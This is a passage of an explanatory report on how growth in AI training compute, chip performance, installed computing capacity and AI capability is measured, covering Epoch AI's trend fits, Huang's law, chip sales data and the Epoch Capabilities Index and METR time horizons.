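It is harder to tell how the growth rate changed. In the same data, compute doubled every 4.5 months after December 2017, but every 5.7 months over the whole period from 2012 to 2022, which is slower than either before or after December 2017. Each part has its own fitted line, and the later line starts about 20 times lower than the earlier one ends. A single line through all ten years has to span this drop, so it is flatter than both. Several very large systems came out near the end of the first period and probably tilted its line upward, while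 the later sample contains many smaller models.

Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that a single trend slowed after 2017. The second was that companies with much larger budgets started a separate trend in late 2015 while ordinary models kept growing as before, so OpenAI's line mixed the two groups. They preferred the second explanation, partly because it fitted the data after 2017 better.

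The weakness of this account is that someone has to decide which models are "large-scale". Sevilla and colleagues first chose them by eye and then found a statistical threshold that gave the same selection. A looser threshold lengthens the large group's doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But the group had only 20 models under the original threshold, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that its slower growth might be noise. Epoch has since replaced the threshold with a ranking by compute.

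Lyzhov's result has a different cause. He compared the largest training run of one year with the largest of another, so one outlier could determine the measured growth rate, and AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. By his estimates, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier, which is growth of about 17% a year, well below Moore's law. The compute used to train language models grew extremely fast in those years, but it started so far below AlphaGo Zero's that the size of the largest run increased little.

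Epoch tentatively suggests that training compute grew quickly before 2018 because early researchers had been using far less than they could have. Once they saw that larger neural networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing hardware. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time measures how fast researchers took up this unused capacity, and that rate was unlikely to last.

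### Kinked fits and the AlphaGo systems

To test for a slowdown, Epoch also fitted lines with a bend, or kink:

ln *C* = *a* + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂ × max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

Here *C* is training compute, *t* is the date and *t*₀ is the date of the kink. The slope is *b*₁ before the kink and *b*₁ + *b*₂ after it. Another version also lets the line jump up or down at *t*₀. Epoch tried different kink dates, each with at least ten models on both sides, and kept the date that gave the best fit.

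A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable numbers. So Epoch compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra adjustable number. For frontier models, the kink lowered the score by 21 to 38 points, depending on the sample, and the kinked line scored better in practically all of 1,000 bootstrap samples. This is strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018.

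The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. These models used most of their compute to simulate games that generated training data, and Epoch considers them untypical of modern AI. The table shows growth at the frontier with and without them.

| Fit to frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | With the two AlphaGo systems | Without them |
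|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 5.3× a year | 5.3× a year |
| Kink, rate after 2018 | 3.3× a year | 4.2× a year |
| Kink and jump, rate after 2018 | 4.4× a year | 4.8× a year |

The two systems hardly affect the slope of the straight line because they fall near the middle of the period it covers, where an unusually high point raises the line without tilting it much. In the kinked fit, they come just before the bend, so they raise the starting point of the recent segment and make its slope lower. Allowing a jump lets the recent segment start at its own level, which removes much of the effect.

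Epoch prefers an estimate of 4.2× per year, with a 90% interval of 3.6–4.9×. The interval reflects the scatter of the models but not the choice between fits. The rates after 2018 in the table range from 3.3× to 4.8×, and all are defensible. Leaving out the AlphaGo systems is reasonable for measuring how fast mainstream AI training grows, but it would be a mistake for measuring the most compute anyone had managed to put into one system.

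The same method shows no such clear change for notable models as a whole. Adding a kink made the BIC score worse by 6 points, and the fitted growth rate rose to 5.6× a year after 2018, with a 90% interval from 3.9× to more than 100,000×. The upper end is so high because, in some bootstrap samples, the best kink fell so late that the recent slope depended on the scatter among only a few models. Compute growth therefore slowed for the largest models, while for notable models as a whole it sped up, if it changed at all. Both groups were then growing at similar rates, so "4–5× a year" is a fair summary of either in recent years.

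### Newcomers catching up

Epoch found that the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models overall. Language models started the period using far less compute than other kinds of models, so part of this growth was catching up, and the rate overstates growth for the most advanced AI.

Training compute for OpenAI's GPT models grew very quickly until they reached the frontier, then more slowly. Epoch lists GPT-1, from June 2018, at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a vision model from the month before had used nearly 500 times as much. GPT-3 followed two years later at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so compute had grown by about 130× a year and GPT-3 was at the frontier. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was only 4.5× a year. Epoch's fit to the five flagship GPT models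 combines both phases and gives 10.9× a year, with an interval of 4× to 63×.

If the frontier grows *g*-fold a year and a group of models that starts a factor of *K* below it catches up in *n* years, the group's average growth is *g* × *K*^(1/*n*) a year. For example, a group that closes a 1,000-fold gap in seven years while the frontier grows 4× a year averages 10.7× a year, even though it can't outpace the frontier once it has caught up. Epoch's kinked fit supports this reading. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to 5.0× a year (interval 3.1–7.3×) in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3.

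This is also a reason to start a series on language models in 2020, as the dashboard does, because an earlier start would include the catch-up period.

### Choosing which models count

Epoch counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the *N* largest at its release, even if later models have overtaken it. With *N* = 1, the series contains only record-setters, so one outlier can exclude all other models for years. When Sevilla and colleagues removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from their record-setters since 2016, the number of models rose from seven to nine, because smaller models became records in their place. The R² of the fitted line rose from 0.66 to 0.93.

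The growth rate barely changes for values of *N* from 5 to 20. Epoch tried every value in that range, and the straight-line rate for 2010–2024 stayed between 5.2× and 5.4× a year. Using a different type of definition changes the rate more. In 2022, Epoch's researchers counted a model as large-scale if its compute was well above the average for its time. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives 3.7× a year instead of 5.3×.

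The rules for notable models have changed as well. In 2024, a model could qualify with 1,000 citations, but Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now sets that threshold at 5,000. A model also qualifies if its training cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Cost depends closely on compute, so this rule partly selects models by compute, the quantity whose growth the trend is supposed to measure. Many recent models meet the cost rule, but few from the early 2010s could have. The rule may therefore explain some of the rise in the growth rate for notable models from 4.1× to 4.7× a year, although new models and revised estimates must have contributed too.

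The choice of time window also changes the result. In Epoch's 2024 data, training compute grew 4.1× a year for notable models and 5.3× a year for frontier models. If the data had stopped in June 2020, the estimates would have been 3.2× and 6.9×. Estimates from very short windows are highly uncertain. For the 27 months up to May 2024, Epoch estimated growth of 4.4× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

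### The effect of the starting point

The endpoint method is tempting for training compute because it is easy to apply to two famous models. Each comparison in the table has a different starting model but the same endpoint, Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, July 2025).

| Starting model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Years to Grok 4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 12.8 | 5.1× |
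| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's 2018 estimate | October 2017 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 7.7 | 2.9× |
| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch's current table | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.7 | 5.8× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.1 | 4.2× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 | 3.9× |

Growth is 2.9× a year when measured from AlphaGo Zero, using OpenAI's compute figure for it, which follows from the 300,000-fold rise since AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend, so starting there makes later growth look slow. Starting from GPT-3 gives 4.2× a year. GPT-3 was also a record training run, but other language models soon reached its level.

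Epoch's current table puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute more than 200 times lower than OpenAI did, and the result doubles to 5.8×. The gap is too large to be an ordinary estimation error. The lower figure probably counts only the compute for updating the network, not for simulating games. Either method is defensible, but a series has to use the same one throughout. At the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero is no longer an outlier, since Google's translation system had used ten times as much compute a year earlier. Epoch's 2024 fits "with AlphaGo" would look quite different with the new figure. The question of whether to count compute used to generate training data also arises for recent language models, which developers train partly on the models' own answers.

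Errors in the Grok 4 estimate affect every row. If the true figure were between a third and three times the estimate, growth since GPT-3 would be between 3.4× and 5.3× a year. The range would be much wider for the 2.3 years since GPT-4, from 2.4× to 6.3× a year, and that doesn't include the uncertainty in the GPT-4 estimate.

### Larger runs since Grok 4

Epoch's 2026 research summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If no run had actually exceeded it by November 2026, average growth in the compute of the largest run since GPT-3 would fall to 3.1× a year. If that compute had instead grown 5× a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

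Larger runs probably exist, but their developers have not disclosed the compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a current model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would bring growth since GPT-3 to about 3.7× a year as of November 2026. The guess is informal and less reliable than even Epoch's speculative records. In May 2026, xAI's parent company SpaceX said in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center, but the quoted passage gives no compute figure.

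Developers may also have had less reason to attempt record training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

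The lull Lyzhov described suggests that a pause of a year or so is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. When he wrote, the record for training compute had barely moved for about three years, but within two more years GPT-4 had raised it to nearly 70 times the compute used for GPT-3. The present pause is harder to interpret because researchers publish less detail than they did in 2021, when outsiders could see that the largest runs had stalled.

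Growth can also be estimated from the size of the computer systems that developers build for training, which relies less on what they disclose. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000–500,000 newer ones due at a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The post estimates that the speed of a frontier training system grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year. The Abilene system could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times GPT-4's total, or growth of 3.8× a year. This is slower than the dashboard's 5× but close to the 4.2× that Epoch found for frontier models after 2018. However, it measures what developers could do with one site, and they may use that capacity for experiments or for serving users instead.

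## Measuring growth in AI chips and in installed computing capacity

Total computing capacity for AI grows much faster than the performance of individual AI chips, because developers also buy more chips every year. The peak speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs has risen by about 62% a year for 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI. The combined computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has recently risen by about 150% a year.

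### The speed of a single chip

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted log-linear regressions to 102 data center GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They took peak speeds mainly from Nvidia's documentation, because no benchmark has results for chips from the whole period.

| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Growth per year, best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 62% | 69% |
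| Speed, 32-bit numbers | 51% | 58% |
| Speed, 64-bit numbers | 20–40% | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Release price | 15% | 23% |
| Power consumption | 5% | 9% |

Because prices rose, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year, which is equivalent to doubling every two years. The best GPU of each year improved faster than GPUs in general, but its price also rose faster, and its speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly.

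Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Intel's desktop processors improved slightly faster than 69% a year in the late 1990s, when shrinking a transistor still increased its speed. Sustaining a similar pace in GPUs has required more power and higher prices. Power draw rose from 171 watts for Nvidia's C870 in 2007 to 1,100 watts for its B300 in 2025.

### Precision, tensor cores and sparsity

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7 and a 16-bit number about 3. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits, but neural networks tolerate coarse rounding. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once, and halving the length usually doubles the peak speed.

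Nvidia has shifted its designs toward shorter number formats. Among its best GPUs, 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. The 20–40% range in the table reflects two groups of chips, those with few 64-bit units and those with many.

Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, are circuits built for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), the main computation in a neural network. An ordinary core performs one multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition) per clock cycle. A first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in one cycle. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiply-adds, so the core performed 64 per cycle.

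These changes put a jump in the middle of the 16-bit series. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed for earlier chips. The new circuits and the tensor cores then raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold within a few years. A tenfold increase over 18 years equals growth of 14% a year, and without it the series would have grown about 43% a year instead of 62%. If the chips are spread evenly over the years, a jump in the middle of the period adds about one and a half times as much to the growth rate estimated by regression, so the rate without the jump would be only about 34%.

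This probably explains much of the gap between published estimates. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware grew 32% a year from 2008 to 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize such estimates for separating tensor operations from other arithmetic and for giving much weight to chips few people use. They are right to include tensor cores when measuring how much faster AI chips have become. But a chip maker can introduce tensor cores only once, so the 62% figure is a poor guide to future growth.

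Sparsity is another way to raise the peak speed. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can skip the operation. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip these multiplications if at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. The advertised speed then doubles, because it includes the skipped multiplications. Counting sparsity adds about 10 percentage points to annual growth at 16 and 32 bits, but the feature speeds up only models whose developers have created that pattern of zeros.

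### Peak speed and achieved speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only when every arithmetic unit always has data to work on. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its memory delivers 3 × 10¹² bytes per second. To reach its peak, the chip must perform about 330 operations for each byte it fetches. A language model that writes text for a single user uses each two-byte parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, or one operation per byte. The chip then runs at about 0.3% of its peak. Serving many users at once raises its speed, because the chip can use each parameter for all of them before it fetches the next.

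Across Nvidia's GPUs, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth grew by 32.5% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. Programs therefore have to reuse data increasingly often to reach the same share of peak speed. A task limited entirely by memory bandwidth speeds up in line with bandwidth, which grew by 23% a year, rather than arithmetic speed, which grew by 62%.

### Huang's law

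Nvidia's own figures for progress are much higher. In a 2018 speech, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that GPUs had sped up certain molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. The 25-fold speedup works out to 1.9× a year. His tenfold figure for Moore's law corresponds to a doubling every 18 months. The usual two-year doubling gives only 5.7-fold growth in five years, which would have made the contrast larger.

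The magazine IEEE Spectrum named the faster trend "Huang's law". According to The Chip Letter's history of the term, a 2020 Wall Street Journal column defined it as performance that "more than" doubles every two years. The same column cited a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, or 2.15× a year, so the law had no agreed rate even then.

In the best-known version of Huang's law, the speed at which a single GPU runs AI models rose 1,000-fold in ten years, or 100% a year. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, summarizes a 2023 talk in which the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, split the gain into four factors.

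| Source of the gain | Factor | OOM | Yearly multiple over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 1.20 | 1.32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 1.10 | 1.29× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.10× |
| Sparsity | 2 | 0.30 | 1.07× |
| All four | 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.00× |

A processor uses energy to read and organize each instruction before it does any arithmetic. In 2012, the largest arithmetic instruction on Nvidia's GPUs performed one multiply-add. Nvidia later added instructions that multiplied short lists of numbers, and then ones that multiplied whole matrices, so each instruction did far more arithmetic for the same overhead.

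Manufacturing contributed only a 2.5-fold gain, although Nvidia moved from what the industry calls a 28-nanometer process to a 5-nanometer one. The Chip Letter puts this at 1/40 of the total. Dividing 2.5 by the total gain of 1,000 gives 1/400, but neither fraction means much, because the factors multiply. In orders of magnitude, manufacturing accounts for 13% of the gain. Even that probably understates its role, because tensor cores need many transistors, and smaller transistors made room for hundreds of these cores on one chip. Technology journalist Joel Hruska was largely right when he argued in 2020 that Huang's law can't exist independently of Moore's law.

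The length of the period is also uncertain. The Chip Letter gives the same 1,000-fold gain over 11 years, from 2012 to 2023, which lowers the annual growth rate from 100% to 87%.

A more serious objection, from Del Sozzo and colleagues, is that Huang's law compares speeds at different precisions, from 16 bits down to 4, and covers only a few recent designs. They say that the resulting rate, 100% a year, is nearly double their own. That fits their 32-bit rate of 51%, but 100% is only about 1.6 times their 16-bit rate of 62%. Ten years of growth at 62% give a 127-fold gain, about an eighth of Nvidia's figure.

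Dally's factors lead to a similar conclusion. Without the number formats, the gain is 62.5-fold, or 51% a year. Without sparsity as well, it is 31-fold, or 41% a year, which is again a doubling every two years. The gain from shorter formats also can't last, because a 4-bit format has at most 16 different values and can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

Nvidia argues that these gains should count because lower precision does useful work. Merritt describes the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as tailored to generative AI and writes that sparsity simplifies a model without making it less accurate. The argument holds only if developers run their models this way and get equally good answers. Each 8-bit operation then replaces a 16-bit one, and the user gets the extra speed. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, so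 peak speeds in the newest format are higher than the speeds most users get.

The Chip Letter settles on a weaker form of the law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin. This is easier to defend than a claim of 100% growth a year, but it gives no testable number.

### Performance per dollar

The speed of the best chip says little about what an average buyer gets. Epoch AI estimates this from the sales and prices of 24 AI chips. For each quarter it calculates

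performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

where the sums run over all the chips. Performance here is peak operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip therefore gets no credit for doubling its speed by halving its precision, which avoids the main problem with Huang's law.

Performance per dollar grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to about 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell already dominated spending, performance per dollar rose by less than 3%.

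Because the series is so uneven, the estimated growth rate depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, which is 40% a year by the endpoint method, compared with 49% by regression. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast. It delivers 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also growth of 49% a year over the nine years.

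Epoch uses constant dollars, converting all spending to 2025 prices. A chip that cost $30,000 in 2023 cost more than that in 2025 dollars, because each dollar bought more in 2023. This correction lowers the early values of performance per dollar and makes growth look faster. In current dollars, the amounts buyers paid at the time, growth was 45% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% is also in current dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year over their period, so their figure would be about 44% in constant dollars, within Epoch's interval.

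Prices are the weakest part of the data. Most AI chips have no list price, and Epoch generally assigns each chip a single price for its whole time on the market. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the kind of profit included in Nvidia's prices. As a result, Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. If Google's share of spending rose, average performance per dollar would rise too, even if no chip became better or cheaper.

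### Chips sold and chips in use

To add up different chips, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 and its B200 as 2.5. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City.

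That total is a stock, the capacity built up over the years, and quarterly sales are the flow that adds to it. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. When the growth rate of sales changes, the stock's growth rate follows with a delay. In this example, no chip ever goes out of use.

| Year | Sold during the year | Growth in sales | Stock at year-end | Growth in stock |
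|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5× | 153.3 | 2.6× |

In the third year, sales growth drops to 2.5×, but the stock still triples. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times as large as in 2024.

People easily confuse growth in total computing capacity with growth in quarterly chip sales. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's total computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7–4.1×, but the regression behind this figure used the chips sold each quarter, so it measured growth in sales. In late October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) put the growth of quarterly sales at 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate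 had been about 6×, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The two estimates differ mostly because they cover different time windows, not because growth slowed sharply within ten months. One year at 6× followed by two years at 2.5× gives 37.5-fold growth, an average of 3.35× a year (the cube root of 37.5). An average that includes 2023 is therefore near 3.3× even if growth has been a constant 2.5× since then. After a third year at 2.5×, the same average would fall to 3.1× without any further slowdown, so 2.5× is the better figure for the current pace.

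The January estimate is also less certain than its interval suggests. Epoch's sales table has incomplete data for the first quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025. A regression on the whole table gives about 3.4× a year, and leaving out those two quarters raises the result to 3.9×. Data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024, so part of the increase in the first quarter of that year comes from wider coverage. Epoch considers this effect minimal because these companies supplied less than 10% of production at the time, but in the table they account for 25% of the computing power sold that quarter. For Nvidia and Google alone, without the incomplete quarters, growth was about 3.6× a year.

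Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI's evidence for this was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July 2026.

Single quarters can differ greatly from the trend. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Annualizing this single quarter would be misleading, because doubling every quarter would mean a 16-fold increase per year.

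Growth in the computing power sold is growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. For the 24 chips with known prices, buyers spent 63% more in 2025 than in 2024 in constant dollars, and each dollar bought 91% more performance, so the computing power sold rose 3.1-fold (1.63 × 1.91). This is higher than the 2.7× for newly installed compute, probably because the two estimates cover different chips and use different versions of the sales data. Performance per dollar contributed more than spending to growth in 2025, which was unusual because most of the switch to Blackwell happened that year. At the longer-run annual rates of 2.5× for computing power sold and 1.49× for performance per dollar, spending would have to grow by about 68% a year.

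A single company's computing capacity can also grow faster than the world total if the company's share of that total rises. Epoch estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster, by about 4× a year, because its hardware also became more efficient.

### The largest systems

Another approach is to follow the largest computer systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiles public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Each system used AI chips and, when it first ran, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. This makes it hard to calculate total capacity but matters less for tracking the leading systems, which are hard to hide.

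According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or 2.5× a year, and their purchase cost doubled every 13 months, or 1.9× a year. These rates imply that performance per dollar grew by about a third each year.

The computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown faster. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The estimate rests on nine records in less than two years, so the choice of starting point affects the result. The endpoint method gives 3.5× a year from Google's site, but 3.2× from the next record, which SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 set three weeks later with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

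In early November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest known site, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace, the capacity of the largest site would grow by only 2.2× a year, though another site could exceed 3.7 million sooner.

The largest site's computing capacity can grow faster than world capacity only while its share of the total rises. This capacity doesn't limit the size of a training run, because a developer can link several sites.

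### Capacity for running AI models

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but much of the world's AI capacity goes to inference (running trained models), which also depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. For example, Nvidia's H200 can generate text faster than the H100 because it has faster memory. Their peak speed is the same, so the two chips count as equal in a measure based on peak FLOP/s.

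Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presents an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales. Capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through many steps and often has to keep a long text in memory, grew 4.6× in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×. Agentic inference performance per unit of 8-bit arithmetic capacity therefore rose by about 77%.

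This is surprising at first, because memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed since 2007. Better connections between chips are a likely reason. A fast network lets many chips split up a large model and read its parameters from all their memories at once. Dally's 1,000-fold gain excludes this effect because it covers a single GPU.

The 4.6× figure is a one-year comparison, not a fitted trend. Performance per dollar went from nearly flat to doubling each year within a single generation of chips, and inference capacity could grow just as unevenly. The figure also applies to only one type of work. Processing short texts for many simultaneous users depends more on arithmetic, so capacity for that work probably grew by closer to 2.6×.

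## Measuring growth in what AI systems can do

Chips and FLOP are inputs to AI, and growth in what AI can do is harder to measure because ability has no natural unit. The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by about 14 points a year, a rise that can't be expressed as a percentage.

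### Why a percentage needs a true zero

To calculate a percentage growth rate, one divides one value by another, which makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the quantity. Statisticians call such scales ratio scales. Transistor counts, FLOP, dollars and hours are all measured on ratio scales. For example, a chip with 2 billion transistors has twice as many as a chip with 1 billion, whether one counts them singly or in thousands.

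Percentage changes in degrees Celsius are not meaningful, because the scale's zero is just the freezing point of water. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is 100% in Celsius but 36% in Fahrenheit, where it is a rise from 50 to 68 degrees. Differences can still be compared, since the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 20 °C to 25 °C in either unit. A scale with meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero is called an interval scale. An ordinal scale, such as a league table, gives only the order.

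Developers usually compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A model that scores 0% on a hard test may still solve easier problems, so the percentage of correct answers has no true zero as a measure of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a person who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets 4.

### Why scores flatten near 100%

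Test scores often follow an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability and *D* is the difficulty of the test. Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit every year.

| Year | *C* − *D* | Score | Gain in percentage points | Growth in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | – | – |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 126% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 86% |
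| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 20% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 8% |

Ability improves at a steady rate, but annual growth in the score falls from 126% to 8%. After the sixth year, the score can't rise by more than 5 points, however good the models become. The faster gains in the middle of the table are just as misleading, because ability didn't improve any faster in those years.

The odds of a correct answer, score / (1 − score), have no upper limit, and in this example they grow 2.7-fold every year. But when scores are high, the odds are very sensitive to mistakes in the test. Lewis notes that faulty questions can keep the highest possible score below 100%, while random guessing earns about 20% on questions with five options.

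### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the ceiling by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones can still separate models that have nearly mastered the easier ones. According to Lewis, it draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch fits the same kind of curve to all of them at once, with an extra number, α, for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

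score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(*C* − *D*))

The fitted *C* is the model's ECI score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Other models have improved by 6 points a year.

The equation contains only the difference between *C* and *D*, so shifting every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty up or down by the same number leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The scale's zero point is therefore arbitrary. A gain of 14 points a year is 8% for a model that scores 175, but that percentage would change if the zero point moved.

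| Change to the scale | Score at the start | Score a year later | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 189 | 8.0% |
| Subtract 100 | 75 | 89 | 18.7% |
| Add 1,000 | 1,175 | 1,189 | 1.2% |

All three rows describe the same progress, so the percentages are meaningless. Epoch has changed the scale before. Lewis reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale and 150 on a later one.

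Two speeds on the index can still be compared, because 14 points a year is 2.3 times as fast as 6 wherever the zero is set. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, made such a comparison in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3× to 3×. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

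Even this kind of comparison assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the size of a point depends on the assumed logistic curve, and that other curves fit the data about as well, though he concedes that a different curve would hardly change the broad trend. He objects more seriously that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many of those released since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Part of the acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the change in benchmarks. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the data would look much the same if progress had really sped up.

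The straight line is also consistent with exponential AI progress. On any one benchmark, each additional point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so steady growth in points is exponential growth in odds. The ECI is the broadest of the common measures and a good way to rank models, but it can't give an annual growth rate to compare with the 41% of Moore's law, which assumes a doubling every two years.

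### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures ability in hours, a unit with a true zero. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The version METR introduced in January 2026 uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

To measure how long each task takes, METR pays professionals to complete it as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions as the AI. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, people typically made about four attempts at a task. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't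 get usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

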